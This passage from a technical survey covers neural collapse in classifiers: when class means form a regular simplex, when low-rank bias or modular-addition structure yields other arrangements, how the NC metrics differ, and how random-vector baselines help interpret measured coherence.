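log( e^(1/τ) + Σ e^(c(j,k)/τ) ) - 1/τ,

where the sum runs over the n-1 other classes. Alcala and colleagues find the minimum by using Jensen's inequality twice. The inequality says that the average of a convex (upward-curving) function over several numbers is at least the value of the function at their average.

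1. The exponential function is convex. Replacing the n-1 cosines of class k with their average therefore cannot raise the loss.
2. Let s be the sum of all n vectors. The inner product of s with the vector of class k is 1 plus the n-1 cosines, so the average cosine is that inner product minus 1, divided by n-1.
3. This makes the lower bound for class k a function of one number, the inner product of s with its vector. The function is increasing and convex, so Jensen's inequality applies again: the average over all classes is at least the function's value at the average inner product.
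4. The average inner product is the squared length of s divided by n, which cannot be negative. The average loss is therefore at least the function's value at 0.
5. To reach this limit, the vectors must sum to zero and each class must have the same cosine with all the others. These conditions again describe a regular simplex.

Such vectors exist only if n is at most d+1. Step 3 relies on the classes being balanced, since every class counts equally in the average. If the classes differ in size, the optimum is usually a different arrangement.

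Step 1 explains why a square is worse than a tetrahedron for four classes, although both have an average cosine of -1/3. At a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.627 for the square and 0.583 for the tetrahedron.

### What the model leaves out

This proof includes neither the inputs nor the network. A real network computes its features from images or text, and some features take larger weights to compute than others. Weight decay penalizes those weights, whereas the model penalizes the length of the features directly, and the two penalties can have different minimizers. Critics also object that a real network's features don't change during training the way free variables would.

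Proofs that include the network need extra assumptions. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) covers only wide networks that end in at least two linear layers, and the simplex itself requires more linear layers. For shallow networks, Hong and Ling found that the conditions for collapse depend on the architecture and the data's signal-to-noise ratio. According to the summary of their work in *CÆNL* (2026), a network can collapse on data with little signal and still generalize poorly.

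The best support for the unconstrained features model comes from Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They studied networks made of residual blocks, which add their output to their input, with a normalization step that fixes the length of the features. They proved that as the number of blocks grows, the lowest-loss solutions for the whole network approach those of the model. The theorem assumes balanced classes and requires identical inputs to have identical labels. Real text violates this requirement whenever the same short context is followed by different words. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches the lowest-loss solutions, but in their experiments on images and text, deeper networks showed more neural collapse.

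### More classes than dimensions

When n exceeds d+1, the lower limit from Jensen's inequality still holds, but no arrangement reaches it. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) simplified the problem by fixing all lengths at 1 and letting the temperature approach zero. In that limit, the optimum depends only on the smallest margin across examples, where an example's margin is the score of its own class minus the highest score of any other class.

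For a class with classifier vector w, the convex hull of the other classifier vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. The feature with the largest possible margin points from the nearest point of this hull toward w, and its margin equals the distance from that point to w. The best classifier vectors therefore maximize the smallest such distance across all classes. Jiang and colleagues call these vectors a softmax code.

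For example, the softmax code for four vectors in a plane is a square, where each vector is at distance 1 from the triangle formed by the other three. If the square becomes a rectangle whose neighboring corners are alternately 60 and 120 degrees apart, the distance falls to 0.87.

A simplex of n vectors has a hull distance of n/(n-1). In d dimensions, the largest possible distance is 1 for d+2 to 2d vectors and below 1 for more. In a plane, the softmax code for four or more classes is a regular polygon with a distance of 1 - cos(360°/n). For 30 classes, that distance is 0.022.

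A softmax code is defined differently from a spherical code, which maximizes the distance between the closest pair of vectors. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two coincide in a plane and for n up to d+1, and conjectured that they always do. Alcala and colleagues extended the proof to n = 2d. These proofs don't cover 100 classes in ten dimensions, so a table of spherical codes gives only a conjectured benchmark for a classifier in that case. Computing the softmax code numerically, as Jiang and colleagues did, is safer.

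Some codes also contain vectors, called rattlers, that can move a little without reducing the smallest distance. Jiang and colleagues found rattlers in 31 of 182 tabulated spherical codes. A deviation in a rattler's position does not increase the loss in the low-temperature limit, so it is not a failure of training.

To test the theory, they reduced the last layer of a ResNet18 image classifier to ten dimensions and trained it on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. At low temperatures, the features of each class contracted to their mean, the means aligned with the classifier vectors, and the smallest hull distance rose toward the computed optimum. Test accuracy was high only at low temperatures. They saw the same trends with two other network designs, on 200 image classes in ten dimensions, and on photographs of 10,000 people in 512 dimensions. On the photographs, the final hull distance increased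 steadily as they lowered the temperature.

This result requires vectors of fixed length. With 30 classes in two dimensions, networks with unit-length vectors spread their classes evenly around a circle. Under ordinary weight decay, the class means had unequal lengths and uneven spacing, and each classifier vector matched its class mean in direction but not in length. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimized free feature vectors without a network, so a lack of network capacity was not the cause. A softmax code is therefore the wrong benchmark for a network trained with ordinary weight decay on more than d+1 classes.

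A softmax code also does not determine which class gets which position. In a simplex this makes no difference, because every pair has the same angle, but in a square each class has two neighbors and one opposite. When Jiang and colleagues trained a two-dimensional network on cars, trucks, cats and dogs, it placed cats next to dogs in all five runs. They then fixed the classifier vectors in each of the three possible assignments. Test accuracy was 89.95% with cats opposite dogs, and 91.90% and 92.13% with the other two assignments. All three have the same hull distances, so the benchmark for a Gram matrix has to allow any reordering of the classes, even though some orders suit the data better.

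### When several arrangements tie

When n classes are placed in d dimensions and n is between d+2 and 2d, many arrangements have the best possible hull distance of 1, so they tie in the low-temperature limit. Alcala and colleagues showed that at any temperature above zero, some of these arrangements have a lower cross-entropy than others. The best ones fill the space with n-d mutually perpendicular simplices. Below a certain temperature, the best arrangement has one simplex as large as possible and opposite pairs in the remaining dimensions. Above a second, higher temperature, the best arrangement has simplices whose sizes are as equal as possible.

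The smallest case in which these winners differ is six vectors in four dimensions. The table gives the loss when each feature equals its classifier vector.

| Arrangement | Pairs at right angles | Loss at τ = 0.25 | Loss at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron and an opposite pair | 8 | 0.0569 | 0.9373 |
| Two triangles in perpendicular planes | 9 | 0.0582 | 0.9361 |
| Two opposite pairs and two single vectors, all on perpendicular axes | 13 | 0.0766 | 0.9866 |

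At low temperatures, the largest cosines dominate the loss. The largest cosine is 0 in all three arrangements, so the one with the fewest right angles has the lowest loss. At high temperatures, the exponentials are nearly linear, and arrangements whose vectors sum to zero differ mainly in their squared cosines. The two triangles then have the lowest loss because they form a tight frame, which has the smallest possible sum of squared cosines. The arrangement with the lowest loss changes at a temperature of about 0.51.

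At a temperature of 1, the losses of the two best arrangements differ by only 0.0012, so training on this loss only weakly favors one over the other. Alcala and colleagues compared softmax codes only with each other. Above zero temperature, some other arrangement could have an even lower loss, and they leave that question open.

### Weight decay across several layers

Even when n is at most d+1, the simplex may not minimize the training objective if weight decay applies to several consecutive layers. Suppose that the scores come from multiplying L matrices, one of which holds the features, and that the same penalty applies to each. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The penalty for producing a singular value of size σ in the product is smallest when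 every matrix contributes a factor of σ^(1/L), and it is then proportional to σ^(2/L). If L = 2, the penalty is proportional to σ itself. If L is large, the penalty is nearly the same for every nonzero singular value, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the rank of the product.

A simplex of n classes has rank n-1. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) compares it with an arrangement of rank n/2, in which the classes form opposite pairs, each pair on its own axis. With ten classes and both arrangements scaled so that the smallest margin is 1, the simplex has nine singular values of 1 and the paired arrangement has five of 2.

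| Matrices L | Cost of a singular value σ | Simplex | Five opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | σ | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | σ^(2/3) | 9 | 7.9 |
| 4 | σ^(1/2) | 9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | σ^(1/5) | 9 | 5.7 |

The pairs also fit the labels at least as well, because every margin is 1 or 2. With three or more matrices, the simplex is therefore not the optimum for ten classes. Garrod and Keating proved that it isn't the optimum for six or more classes with three matrices, or for four or more classes with four or more matrices. An even lower rank becomes optimal as L grows. Rank 2 is always enough to classify perfectly, because in any set of distinct unit vectors in a plane, each vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other.

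*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) had already found a similar effect for squared error in layers that replace negative values with zero. It constructs a solution whose rank grows only like √n and proves that, with enough classes and layers, this solution achieves a better value of the training objective than the collapsed one. Shrinking each class to a point remains optimal in the same model. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and Brugiapaglia, 2024) connects the two effects by showing that, wherever training comes to rest, less spread within the classes forces the weight matrices closer to rank n or lower. Low rank can therefore disturb only the angles, so a network can have tight classes and still be far from a simplex even after training has finished.

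Real networks show the effect under strong weight decay. Súkeník and colleagues attached five plain layers to a residual network and trained it on ten-class problems. The class means in the third of these layers had rank 8 or 9 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 5 to 7 for MNIST digits, compared with 10 for the collapsed solution.

Many networks approach a simplex even when it isn't the optimum. Garrod and Keating showed that under weak weight decay, some simplex solutions are stationary points where the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction, so gradient descent can settle there. The simplex also has almost the lowest possible total when the penalty is weak. In wide layers, far more settings of the weights produce a simplex than any given low-rank arrangement. In their experiments, networks with wider layers or weaker decay ended at a simplex more often. Finding a simplex therefore doesn't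 prove that it was the optimum, and a network with a different arrangement may have reached a lower total.

The low-rank results are compatible with the 2025 theorem that deep residual networks approach collapse, because depth affects the penalty differently in residual networks. Residual blocks can split one large change into many small steps. If each of L blocks contributes a step of size 1/L, the squares of the steps add up to only 1/L, so the penalty on the blocks shrinks toward zero as depth grows. In the limiting problem of Súkeník and colleagues, only the final weight matrix has a penalty, and low rank does not reduce that penalty. A researcher should therefore count only the plain layers that share the penalty.

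### Modular addition: a circle instead of a simplex

Modular addition is an extreme case. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. The 97 classes are balanced, so the usual benchmark is a simplex in 96 dimensions. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang report that the classifier vectors instead form a circle in two dimensions, as do the input vectors for the numbers.

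Neighboring vectors on this circle are 3.7 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.998, whereas the cosine between any two vectors in the simplex would be -0.010. The network solves the task, including sums it never saw in training, even though it almost completely fails to match the simplex.

Tan, Gai and Zhang compared the total objective for the two arrangements, with all classifier vectors at length 1. The simplex has only a limited advantage in the loss. Its cosines are all close to 0, so each wrong class adds about e^0 = 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, apart from a common factor. On the circle, at a temperature of 1, a wrong class adds e^(cos θ), which averages 1.266 over all angles. The difference in loss is about log 1.266, or 0.236. Adding classes fills the circle more densely but hardly changes this average, so the advantage of the simplex stays roughly constant as n grows.

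A plain sum-of-squares penalty is 97 for both arrangements. But if weight decay acts on two matrices whose product is the classifier matrix, the penalty is the sum of the singular values. The circle has two singular values of 6.96, which add up to 13.93. The simplex has 96 singular values of 1.005, which add up to 96.50. The circle's penalty is therefore 82.57 lower, and this difference grows in proportion to n.

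The arrangements tie when the penalty strength equals the advantage in loss divided by the saving, 0.236/82.57, or about 0.0029. With a stronger penalty, the circle has the lower total. This threshold falls roughly as 1/n, so for 1,000 classes it would be about 0.00025.

These figures depend heavily on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, unit-length vectors separate 97 classes poorly, and even the simplex gives the correct class a probability of only about 3%. Making the features ten times as long has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.1. The same formulas then give the simplex an advantage of about 2.5, and the threshold rises to 0.030. The comparison covers only two candidates, so it cannot show that the circle is better than every other arrangement.

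The calculation also doesn't use the fact that the classes are numbers. It would give the same result for 97 species of animals if the network could place their features precisely enough on a circle. Modular addition makes this precision easy because adding numbers modulo 97 is the same as adding angles on a circle. Tan, Gai and Zhang argue that the classifier vectors settle into a plane first, after which the loss pushes the input vectors only within a matching plane and weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it. For unrelated classes, no such rule links the inputs to positions on a circle, and the simplex remains the natural benchmark unless low rank saves enough.

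### Conditions to confirm before calling a gap a failure

- The loss and the bias match the benchmark. Cross-entropy leads to a simplex, as does squared error with a free bias, but squared error without a bias leads to perpendicular classifier vectors. Networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs need a different benchmark.
- The classes have equal numbers of examples, and identical inputs always have the same label.
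- Fixed lengths or weight decay rule out stretched solutions with the same scores, and the decay is not strong enough to shrink the vectors to zero.
- If n exceeds d+1, the vectors have fixed lengths, the temperature is low, and the comparison allows for ties, rattlers and any order of the classes.
- Few plain layers share the weight decay, or the simplex still has a lower total cost than opposite pairs and a circle.
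- The labels have no structure, such as a cycle, that makes a low-dimensional arrangement easy to compute.
- The benchmark has a lower total of loss and penalty than the arrangement the network learned. If the learned arrangement has the lower total, the benchmark was wrong. If the benchmark does, the optimizer or the length of training may explain the gap.

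## Measuring the distance from the optimum

Papers on neural collapse use the labels NC1, NC2 and NC3 for several different formulas, and two common versions of NC1 can differ by a factor of 60 on the same network. A reported distance from the optimum therefore means little without the formula and procedure used to compute it.

### Choosing the layer, checkpoint and data

For a classifier, the natural layer to measure is the last one before the final weight matrix. Some training methods add a small network, called a projection head, after that layer, apply the loss to the head's output, and discard the head when training ends. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, trained ResNet18 networks this way on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Their measure of spread within classes was 0.79 with a one-layer head and 2.99 with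 a two-layer head. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a loss arranges the features at the head's output. A large spread in the layer before the head therefore doesn't show that training missed its optimum.

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho started the terminal phase at the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.6% on ImageNet or 99.9% on the other datasets. They didn't require 100% because some training images are mislabeled. Measuring the distance at several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) after that epoch shows whether it is still falling. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) measured at every epoch and dated collapse to the first epoch when a ratio of spreads fell below 0.01. For some activation functions and for shallow networks,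 the ratio levelled off between 0.03 and 0.08, so Rupa used a threshold of 0.05 in those cases. The date of collapse therefore depends on the threshold as well as the network.

To test whether training reached the optimum of its own objective, researchers should compute features from the training examples, since only those enter the objective. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) takes all eight of its collapse measurements on training data. Random changes to the images, such as crops and flips, add spread within classes, so Rupa trained without them. Researchers should also switch off dropout, which deletes random entries of the feature vectors, before recording features.

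### From features to a Gram matrix

1. Run every training example through the network and record its d-dimensional feature vector.
2. Average the feature vectors of each class.
3. Center these averages by subtracting their own mean from each. The results are the class means, and they sum to zero.
4. Normalize. Dividing each class mean by its own length leaves only the angles. Dividing all of them by one common number keeps the differences in length.
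5. Compute the Gram matrix.
6. Compare this matrix with the Gram matrix of the target, normalized in the same way.

Some papers center representations by subtracting the average over all examples instead of the average of the class means. The two are equal when all classes have the same number of examples. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) compared them on trained networks and found that its measures differed by only 0.5% to 0.6%. When class sizes are very unequal, the average over all examples is weighted toward the large classes, and the centered class means no longer sum to zero.

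Papers also differ in whether they subtract the mean from the classifier vectors before measuring them. Papyan, Han and Donoho did not, while *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026) does. Adding the same vector to every classifier vector changes all the scores for an example by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same, but the angles change. Take three unit classifier vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane and add to each a common vector of length 1 at right angles to that plane. Every cosine rises from -0.5 to 0.25. Subtracting the mean removes the common vector and restores -0.5. Reporting the cosines with and without centering distinguishes a common shift from an error in the arrangement itself. Zhao and colleagues track the common shift with a separate measure called NC0.

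### A worked example with three classes

Suppose three class means lie in a plane at 0, 110 and 235 degrees, with lengths 0.819, 0.819 and 0.940. They sum to zero, and their Gram matrix is as follows.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.671 | -0.229 | -0.442 |
| Class 2 | -0.229 | 0.671 | -0.442 |
| Class 3 | -0.442 | -0.442 | 0.883 |

Each row sums to zero, which is a check that the centering worked. The angles between the class means are 110, 125 and 125 degrees, so the cosines are -0.342, -0.574 and -0.574. In a regular simplex, all three cosines would be -0.5. The mean absolute deviation from -0.5 is 0.10, and the standard deviation of the lengths is about 7% of their average.

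These two deviations are not independent. Three vectors that sum to zero form a closed triangle when laid end to end, so by the law of sines each length is proportional to the sine of the angle between the other two vectors. Angles of 110, 125 and 125 degrees therefore require lengths in the ratio 0.940 to 0.819 to 0.819, and counting the unequal lengths as a second failure would count one distortion twice.

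Because the class means sum to zero, equal angles between every pair imply equal lengths, for any number of classes. Let c be the cosine of the shared angle, S the sum of the lengths, and a the length of class j's mean. The inner product of the summed means with the unit vector along class j's mean is a + c(S - a). This must be zero, so a = -cS/(1-c), which is the same for every class. With four or more classes, equal lengths do not imply equal angles. For example, the vectors from the center of a square to its corners have equal lengths and sum to zero, but the angles between them are 90 and 180 degrees.

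### Statistics for lengths and angles

Each of the three statistics that Papyan, Han and Donoho tracked for lengths and angles misses some departures from the optimum. The variation of the norms, the standard deviation of the n lengths divided by their average, does not depend on angles, so it is zero for both a square and a tetrahedron.

The spread of the cosines is their standard deviation over all pairs of classes. It is zero whenever all angles are equal, whatever their size. Zero spread implies a simplex if the class means are centered, but uncentered classifier vectors can have zero spread without forming a simplex, like the three vectors with cosines of 0.25.

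Their remaining statistic is the average absolute deviation of the cosines from -1/(n-1), and it does not include the lengths. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative deviations from canceling. In the three-class example, one cosine is 0.158 too high and two are 0.074 too low, so the signed deviations average only 0.004.

Coherence describes the worst pair instead of the average one, but for class means it can identify the wrong pair because it uses absolute cosines. In the example, coherence is 0.574, which comes from the two pairs that are too far apart. The largest signed cosine is -0.342, which correctly identifies classes 1 and 2 as the pair a classifier is most likely to confuse.

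Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, combined lengths and angles in one number. If G is the Gram matrix, I the identity matrix and J the matrix of ones, their distance is

‖ G/‖G‖ - (I - J/n)/√(n-1) ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both terms have norm 1, so the overall scale drops out. The distance is zero only for an exact simplex with equal lengths, and it never exceeds √2. It is 0.188 in the three-class example. One number cannot show whether the lengths or the angles are at fault, and Zhou and colleagues apply the formula to uncentered classifier vectors, where a common shift also increases it.

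The formula needs a different target when d is below n-1. For squared error with weight decay and a bias, Zhou and colleagues proved that the optimum is then a best rank-d approximation of the simplex. The vectors in this approximation need not have equal lengths or angles. Many arrangements qualify, because the n-1 nonzero eigenvalues of a simplex's Gram matrix are all equal and any d of the corresponding directions can remain. It is therefore safer to check whether the Gram matrix of the learned vectors has d equal eigenvalues and the rest zero.

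Koromilas and colleagues compute effective rank from the eigenvalues of the between-class covariance, which are the Gram matrix's nonzero eigenvalues divided by n. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p, and the effective rank is exp(-Σ p log p). If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. For centered class means, it reaches n-1 only when they form a regular simplex. Classifier vectors can reach n-1 without forming one, because reversing one vector of a regular simplex doesn't change the effective rank.

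Effective rank also changes very little near its maximum. In the three-class example, it is 1.96 out of 2, or 98% of the ideal value, even though one angle is 10 degrees too small. An effective rank at 98% of the optimum is therefore not comparable with a 2% error in the cosines.

### One bad pair among many

With 100 classes there are 4,950 pairs, and an average over them can hide a serious error. For example, centering turns 100 perpendicular unit vectors into a perfect simplex. But if two of them are first tilted toward each other, within the plane they span, until their cosine is 0.9, those two classes end up only 26 degrees apart.

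| Statistic | Perfect simplex | Three-class example | 100 classes, one close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation of the norms | 0 | 6.6% | 0.13% |
| Spread of the cosines | 0 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| Mean absolute deviation of the cosines | 0 | 0.102 | 0.0007 |
| Largest cosine minus -1/(n-1) | 0 | 0.158 | 0.907 |
| Distance between normalized Gram matrices | 0 | 0.188 | 0.126 |
| Effective rank | n-1 | 1.96 of 2 | 98.0 of 99 |

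The 100-class arrangement looks more than a hundred times better than the three-class one by mean absolute deviation, but its largest cosine is nearly six times as far from the target. The close pair accounts for only a quarter of the total absolute deviation. Centering spreads the rest over the other 4,949 pairs, which the tilt had not changed.

Researchers should plot all the pairwise cosines, with a line at -1/(n-1), and list the closest pairs by name. A single cosine of 0.9 between two breeds of dog indicates a different problem from a slight widening of the whole distribution. Even ImageNet's thousand classes give only 499,500 cosines, few enough for a histogram. Estimating how wide the distribution would be by chance requires a baseline.

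Class means can also hide badly placed examples. Zhou and colleagues object that the usual measures give only an overall view, and they add a margin for each example. They center the feature vector and the classifier vectors, take the cosine between the feature and its own class's vector, and subtract the largest cosine with any other class's vector. At full collapse onto a simplex, every example has a margin of n/(n-1), where n is the number of classes, or 1.11 for ten classes. A negative margin means the feature is closer in angle to a wrong class's vector than to its own. Sorting the margins from lowest to highest shows which examples are placed worst.

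The choice of statistic can reverse a ranking of networks. On CIFAR-100, Koromilas and colleagues compared cross-entropy training with their own loss, which fixes all lengths at 1. The effective rank of the class means was 57.1 out of a possible 99 with cross-entropy and 99.0 with the new loss. Another measure, ideally 0, compares the entropy of the class means' Gram matrix with that of the classifier vectors' Gram matrix. It favored cross-entropy, at 0.13 against 0.30 for the new loss. They argue that such entropy measures mainly reflect the redundancy of the vectors rather than the geometry of collapse. Two sets of vectors with equal entropies can have different angles, so effective rank is the stronger evidence here.

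### Alignment of classifier vectors with class means

Papers use the name NC3 for three alignment formulas that measure different things. Papyan, Han and Donoho divide the matrix of classifier vectors and the matrix of class means each by its Frobenius norm, then take the squared distance between the results. Rupa averages the cosine between each classifier vector and its class mean over all classes and subtracts the average from 1, which ignores the vectors' lengths. Zhou and colleagues multiply the two matrices to get a table of scores for every pair of classifier vector and class mean, then compare it with the simplex's Gram matrix using the same distance as Papyan, Han and Donoho.

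These measures can give different values for the same arrangement. The stretched triangle from the previous section gives the same scores as a perfect simplex, so the distance of Zhou and colleagues, which depends only on the scores, is 0. The squared distance between the normalized matrices is 0.40, and Rupa's measure is 0.11.

Alignment can also be perfect when the shared arrangement isn't a simplex. If the classifier vectors in the worked example were exact copies of the class means at 0, 110 and 235 degrees, the measures of Rupa and of Papyan, Han and Donoho would both be 0, but the product-based distance would be 0.188. A product of the two matrices combines alignment and simplex geometry, so these two properties need separate measurements.

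Koromilas and colleagues use another version, the average squared distance between each example's feature vector and its class's classifier vector. This average also rises with the spread within classes, so a high value may be unrelated to the direction of the class means.

### Spread within classes

The within-class covariance describes how features scatter around their class mean, and the between-class covariance describes how the class means scatter around zero. The trace of a covariance matrix is the total variance over all directions.

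The simple measure, which Rupa and *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* use, is the trace of the within-class covariance divided by the trace of the between-class covariance. Papyan, Han and Donoho instead multiply the within-class covariance by the pseudoinverse of the between-class covariance, take the trace and divide by n. The pseudoinverse inverts a matrix in the directions where it isn't zero and ignores the others, so this trace is the sum of the ratios of within-class to between-class variance along each principal direction of the class means. It excludes variation outside the span of the class means.

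The pseudoinverse measure and the plain ratio can disagree on as few as four points. Let one class have features at (1, 1) and (1, -1) and the other at (-1, 1) and (-1, -1). The class means are (1, 0) and (-1, 0), so the between-class variance is 1, all of it horizontal, and the within-class variance is 1, all of it vertical. The pseudoinverse measure is 0, which would mean full collapse, while the plain ratio is 1, because the features scatter as much within the classes as between them.

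The pseudoinverse measure can also be larger than the plain ratio. Suppose three classes have between-class variances of 1 and 0.01 in two perpendicular directions and a within-class variance of 0.01 in each. The plain ratio is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02. The ratios in the two directions are 0.01 and 1, so the pseudoinverse measure is 1.01/3, or about 0.34. Nearly all of that value comes from the direction in which the class means hardly differ.

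This sensitivity causes problems in practice. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, found that the 999th eigenvalue of the between-class covariance was only about 0.002 in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Dividing by such small values inflates the measure, and rounding errors add spurious small eigenvalues that the software has to cut off at an arbitrary threshold. Xu and Liu propose an index that inverts the total covariance instead of the between-class covariance, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Invertible linear transformations of the features don't change this index, so it is suitable for comparing how well new linear classifiers could use the features. But because such transformations can change every angle, the index doesn't measure how close the features are to the simplex.

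Computing the pseudoinverse also takes a lot of computation for large models. Li and colleagues describe a pairwise alternative that takes less, which divides the sum of two classes' variances by twice the squared distance between their means. It also shows which classes overlap. The plain ratio takes little computation too. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) shows how to compute both traces from the inner products between examples, without forming a covariance matrix.

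Rank is a poor substitute for these measures because it describes the shape of the scatter, not its size. Koromilas and colleagues report the effective rank within classes and give 0 as its ideal, but their formula gives at least 1 for any nonzero scatter, and the value stays the same if the scatter shrinks a thousandfold in every direction. Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use the name "numerical rank", but for different formulas, which they apply to the uncentered features of one class. For singular values of 3 and 1, Zhou's formula gives (3+1)²/(9+1), or 1.6, and Li's gives (9+1)/9, or about 1.11.

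Thresholds do not carry over between measures either. Suppose ten classes form a perfect simplex in 512 dimensions and the features scatter equally in all directions. The pseudoinverse measure includes scatter only in the nine dimensions that the class means span, while the plain ratio includes all 512. The plain ratio is then 63 times as large, so a network could meet a threshold of 0.01 on the pseudoinverse measure and far exceed it on the plain ratio. *CÆNL* warns that a low value on either measure would not establish the angles of a simplex or the alignment of the classifier.

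Xu and Liu found that as their ResNet50 trained, the within-class variance inside the span of the class means fell steadily while the variance outside it kept rising. They proved that the loss permits this when d exceeds n and weight decay applies to the classifier but not directly to the features, because features can then scatter by any amount at right angles to all the classifier vectors without changing any score. The unconstrained features model rules out such scatter only because it penalizes the features. Reporting the two variances separately shows whether a large plain ratio reflects scatter that could affect classification or scatter that doesn't change the scores.

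## Telling a real deviation from chance and measurement error

Random vectors come very close to the optimum by some statistics, and noise in the class means can make a poor arrangement look like a simplex. To interpret a measured gap from the optimum, researchers need to know what the same procedure gives for random vectors and for class means that contain only noise.

### Average overlap in random vectors

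If every direction is equally likely, the mean squared cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is 1/d. This is because a unit vector's squared cosines with d perpendicular axes sum to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value when the vector is random. Any fixed vector can serve as one of the axes. The squared Welch bound from the second section, (n-d)/(d(n-1)), is 1/d multiplied by (n-d)/(n-1). That factor is almost 1 when n is much larger than d, so the squared bound is then close to the mean for random vectors.

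*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracted a dictionary of 32,000 feature vectors in 768 dimensions from a vision model. Random vectors of this number and dimension have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0361, and the lowest possible value is only 1.2% less, at 0.0356. A learned dictionary with a value of 0.036 could therefore have been carefully optimized or not optimized at all.

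Average overlap is more informative when n is closer to d. If n is 2d, for example, the lowest possible root-mean-square cosine is about 29% below the random value. For any n, a root-mean-square cosine far above 1/√d means that the vectors cluster or leave some dimensions nearly unused.

### The largest overlap and the tails

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the distribution of the cosine x between two random unit vectors in d dimensions. Its density is proportional to (1-x²)^((d-3)/2), which is close to a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√d when d is large. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.22 is about six standard deviations from zero. That is very rare for a single pair, but 32,000 random vectors form 512 million pairs. The largest absolute cosine among them is typically about 0.22, and it lies between 0.21 and 0.23 in 95% of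 random draws.

*Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024) gives a simpler estimate. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than √(4 ln n/d) is about 1/n², and there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so at least half of random draws should have no overlap above that value, which is 0.232 here.

Optimized vectors have much lower coherence. A numerical search by Fel and colleagues, which took six hours on a graphics processor, reached 0.0659. An even lower value is possible. Because 256 is a power of 4, the mutually unbiased bases described in the second section exist in 256 dimensions, with a cosine of 0 or 1/16 between any two vectors. Taking 125 of these bases gives exactly 32,000 vectors with a coherence of 0.0625, and they occupy only a third of the 768 dimensions.

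| 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions | Root-mean-square cosine | Largest absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.0361 | about 0.22 |
| Frame from the numerical search | at least 0.0356 | 0.0659 |
| 125 unbiased bases in 256 of the dimensions | 0.0623 | 0.0625 |
| Welch bound | 0.0356 | 0.0356 |

The unbiased bases are the better packing because their largest cosine is less than a third of that for random vectors, even though their root-mean-square cosine is 73% higher. Comparing only the averages would rank the two sets in the wrong order.

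About 7% of random pairs, or 35 million, have an absolute cosine above 0.0659, while the optimized frame has no pairs above that value. The chance that any random pair has an absolute cosine above 0.25 is about 0.1%, so a dictionary with several pairs at 0.5 contains clusters that random placement would not produce.

Tests based on extreme angles can miss some departures from randomness. Cai and colleagues simulated a test that rejects random placement when the smallest angle is too small. In five dimensions, it detected strongly correlated coordinates in 99% of trials. When points were drawn evenly from a cube, so that their directions had no preferred axis but were concentrated toward the corners, it rejected random placement in only 7% of trials, compared with 4% when the directions were random.

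All these figures assume that every direction is equally likely. Activations of real networks usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a dictionary that reconstructs them will favor the same directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used two kinds of random vectors, one uniform over the sphere and one with the same covariance as the activations. If nearly all the variance lay evenly in 100 of 768 dimensions, the covariance-matched vectors would have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.1 instead of 0.036. A dictionary at 0.1 would then look clustered compared with the uniform vectors, even though it matched random vectors with the activations' covariance. Reporting both comparisons helps distinguish clustering due to unequal variance across dimensions from any additional clustering.

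### Whether random placement is already near-optimal

According to a popular argument, random placement is nearly optimal in high dimensions, so arranging features carefully during training would help very little. The reasoning is that each vector excludes a cap of directions around it and only so many caps fit on the sphere, which supposedly keeps the coherence above roughly √(2 ln n/d). This is also the leading term in the formula for a random vector's overlap with its closest neighbor.

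For 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, that limit would be 0.164, but the numerical frame is far below it at 0.0659, so the limit must be wrong. It assumes that if all vectors are at least an angle θ apart, caps of radius θ around them cannot overlap, but they can. Only caps of radius θ/2 have to be disjoint, and many more of those fit. *Two are better than one* (2011) gives a valid lower limit on coherence for very large sets, 1 - 2n^(-1/(d-1)). Here it equals -0.97, which excludes nothing, and it becomes positive only when n exceeds 2^767.

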